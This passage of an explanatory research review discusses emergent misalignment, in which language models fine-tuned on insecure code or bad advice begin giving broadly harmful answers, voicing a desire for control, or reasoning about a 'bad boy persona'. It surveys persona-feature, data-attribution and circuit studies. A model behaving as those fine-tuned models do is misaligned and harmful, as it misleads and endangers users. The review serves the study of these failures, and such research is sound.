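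Fine-tuning may also weaken features that support good behaviour. After Llama was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 22.9 per cent of its answers were harmful. Strengthening a feature connected with the model describing itself as an assistant reduced this to 1.7 per cent. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up by OpenAI, likewise found several features that had become less active and could restore good behaviour when strengthened.

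Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from human text in pretraining. When it then trains on insecure code, becoming more like a careless or malicious character makes that code easier to predict, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour. This would explain why the change is so broad. The explanation is still an inference, because the experiments don't separate the pressure to predict the code from other reasons why the features might have become more active.

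### Other explanations of the spread

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Erosion of safety training can't fully explain that result, although the model might still have lost some of its general training to be helpful.

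Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to the persona account for a different reason. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average fine-tuning prompt. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models merely told to act like an evil character didn't show this pattern.

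Expressing the same training content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent. The internal directions associated with misalignment were very similar between models trained on medical advice and those trained on financial advice, but nearly unrelated between the medical-advice models and those trained on insecure code.

These results count against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to one evil character. They are compatible with persona features that become more active on some prompts than others, or with different characters for different datasets. Wang and colleagues' own results also count against a single character, since models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have tested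 the rival explanations on different models, data and training setups, so the results don't yet show which explanation is better.

### Which examples were responsible?

Several studies from 2026 try to trace the harmful answers to particular training text. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of harmful answers from a fine-tuned model. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient is closer to those of the harmful answers 60 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 87 per cent for a Mistral model, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

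This is a correlation. The models had already trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, which could itself have made the gradients different. The team didn't remove the highest-scoring insecure examples and retrain to see whether the harmful answers disappeared.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ran a test of this kind. They adapted influence functions to estimate how much each example affects an internal feature rather than a particular answer. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, ranked the examples and retrained. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the models' scores for evil or sycophantic behaviour in every setting, and training on only those examples raised the scores. These results show only that the selected examples mattered as a group. *TAME* (2026) tries to identify which tokens within the training replies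 produce the effect.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for pretraining text that might have produced the persona features. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so the researchers used a million web pages from a similar collection. The pages that activated the features most were often about villains, domination or manipulation. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that such pages caused the models to learn the features.

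They then fine-tuned models on some of the pages. After fine-tuning on lightly edited human text, at most 4.6 per cent of answers were harmful and coherent, and in that case another 32 per cent were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages produced up to 10.4 per cent harmful answers, with much less incoherence. With the same model and training settings, questions and answers based on random pages produced 4.0 per cent. The content evidently mattered, but so did the question-and-answer format or the language model's wording. These experiments intervened on fine-tuning, so they don't test how the features arose in pretraining.

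### Why only some of the answers are harmful

A fine-tuned model can give both harmful and harmless answers to the same question. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They sampled eight answers to each of 168 questions outside the training subjects, and between 27 and 35 per cent of the answers were harmful, depending on the copy.

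They also compared one harmful and one harmless answer to each of nine test questions. After fine-tuning, the average log-probability per token of the two answers differed by no more than 0.022. On ten other questions, fine-tuning had moved this difference towards the harmful answer by about 0.29 per token. For two 100-token answers, that shift would raise the log-odds of the harmful one by 29. Fine-tuning seems to have made answers that were once extremely unlikely about as likely as harmless ones. However, the comparison covers only two answers per question, all written by the copy trained on medical advice.

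The persona feature can't explain why one sample is harmful and another from the same prompt isn't, because its activity is identical in both until the sampled words differ. An early word that suits a malicious character might make the feature more active, which might then make the rest of the answer harmful. One could test this by replacing the opening words of harmless samples with those of harmful ones, generating the rest again, and measuring the feature's activity and how often the answers are harmful.

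We can still explain a single harmful answer well if we compare the effects of bad and good fine-tuning data. In the experiments by Vetter and colleagues, the smallest difference was between 40 harmful answers out of 240 with bad data and 1 out of 240 with good data. If we take these rates at face value, at least 39 of every 40 harmful answers depended on the bad data. We can therefore be much more confident that bad data contributed to one of these answers than that the changes in GPT-5.1 contributed to one mention of a goblin.

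Haseeb and Tahir provide similar evidence for part of the internal computation by replacing the output of five attention heads in each copy with what the original model would have computed. On nine questions with 16 samples each, harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the copy trained on financial advice. At least three quarters of its harmful answers therefore depended on how fine-tuning had changed those heads' outputs. In the medical copy, harmful answers fell only from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect on any of the copies.

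The wording of a question helps explain why it got a harmful answer when another question didn't. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, its rate of harmful answers varied between questions, and that adding a coding template to a question tended to raise the rate.

### A word and a character

The evidence about emergent misalignment is stronger mainly because researchers could create the behaviour on purpose. They chose the fine-tuning data, trained comparison models on good examples and changed the suspected features directly. Other groups could repeat much of this work on open-weight models. OpenAI had to work backwards from a behaviour that had already appeared in a commercial product, and outsiders can't inspect the reward or the training data.

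Mentions of goblins are easier to measure than harmful answers, because a program can count a word, while deciding whether an answer is harmful requires a judge. When Li and colleagues compared their judge model's scores with human ratings of 200 answers, the correlation was only about 0.6.

The first case traces a word to a reward, and the second traces a broad change in behaviour to training examples, by way of an internal feature. The type of training doesn't explain this difference, because Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers. Some of the resulting models began to mention characters such as a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

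An internal feature of the model may also have contributed to the goblins. OpenAI found that the model also used "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" unusually often, which suggests that training had strengthened something broader than a single word. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a search for such a feature. If researchers found one, they could weaken it and see whether the model mentioned all these creatures less often.
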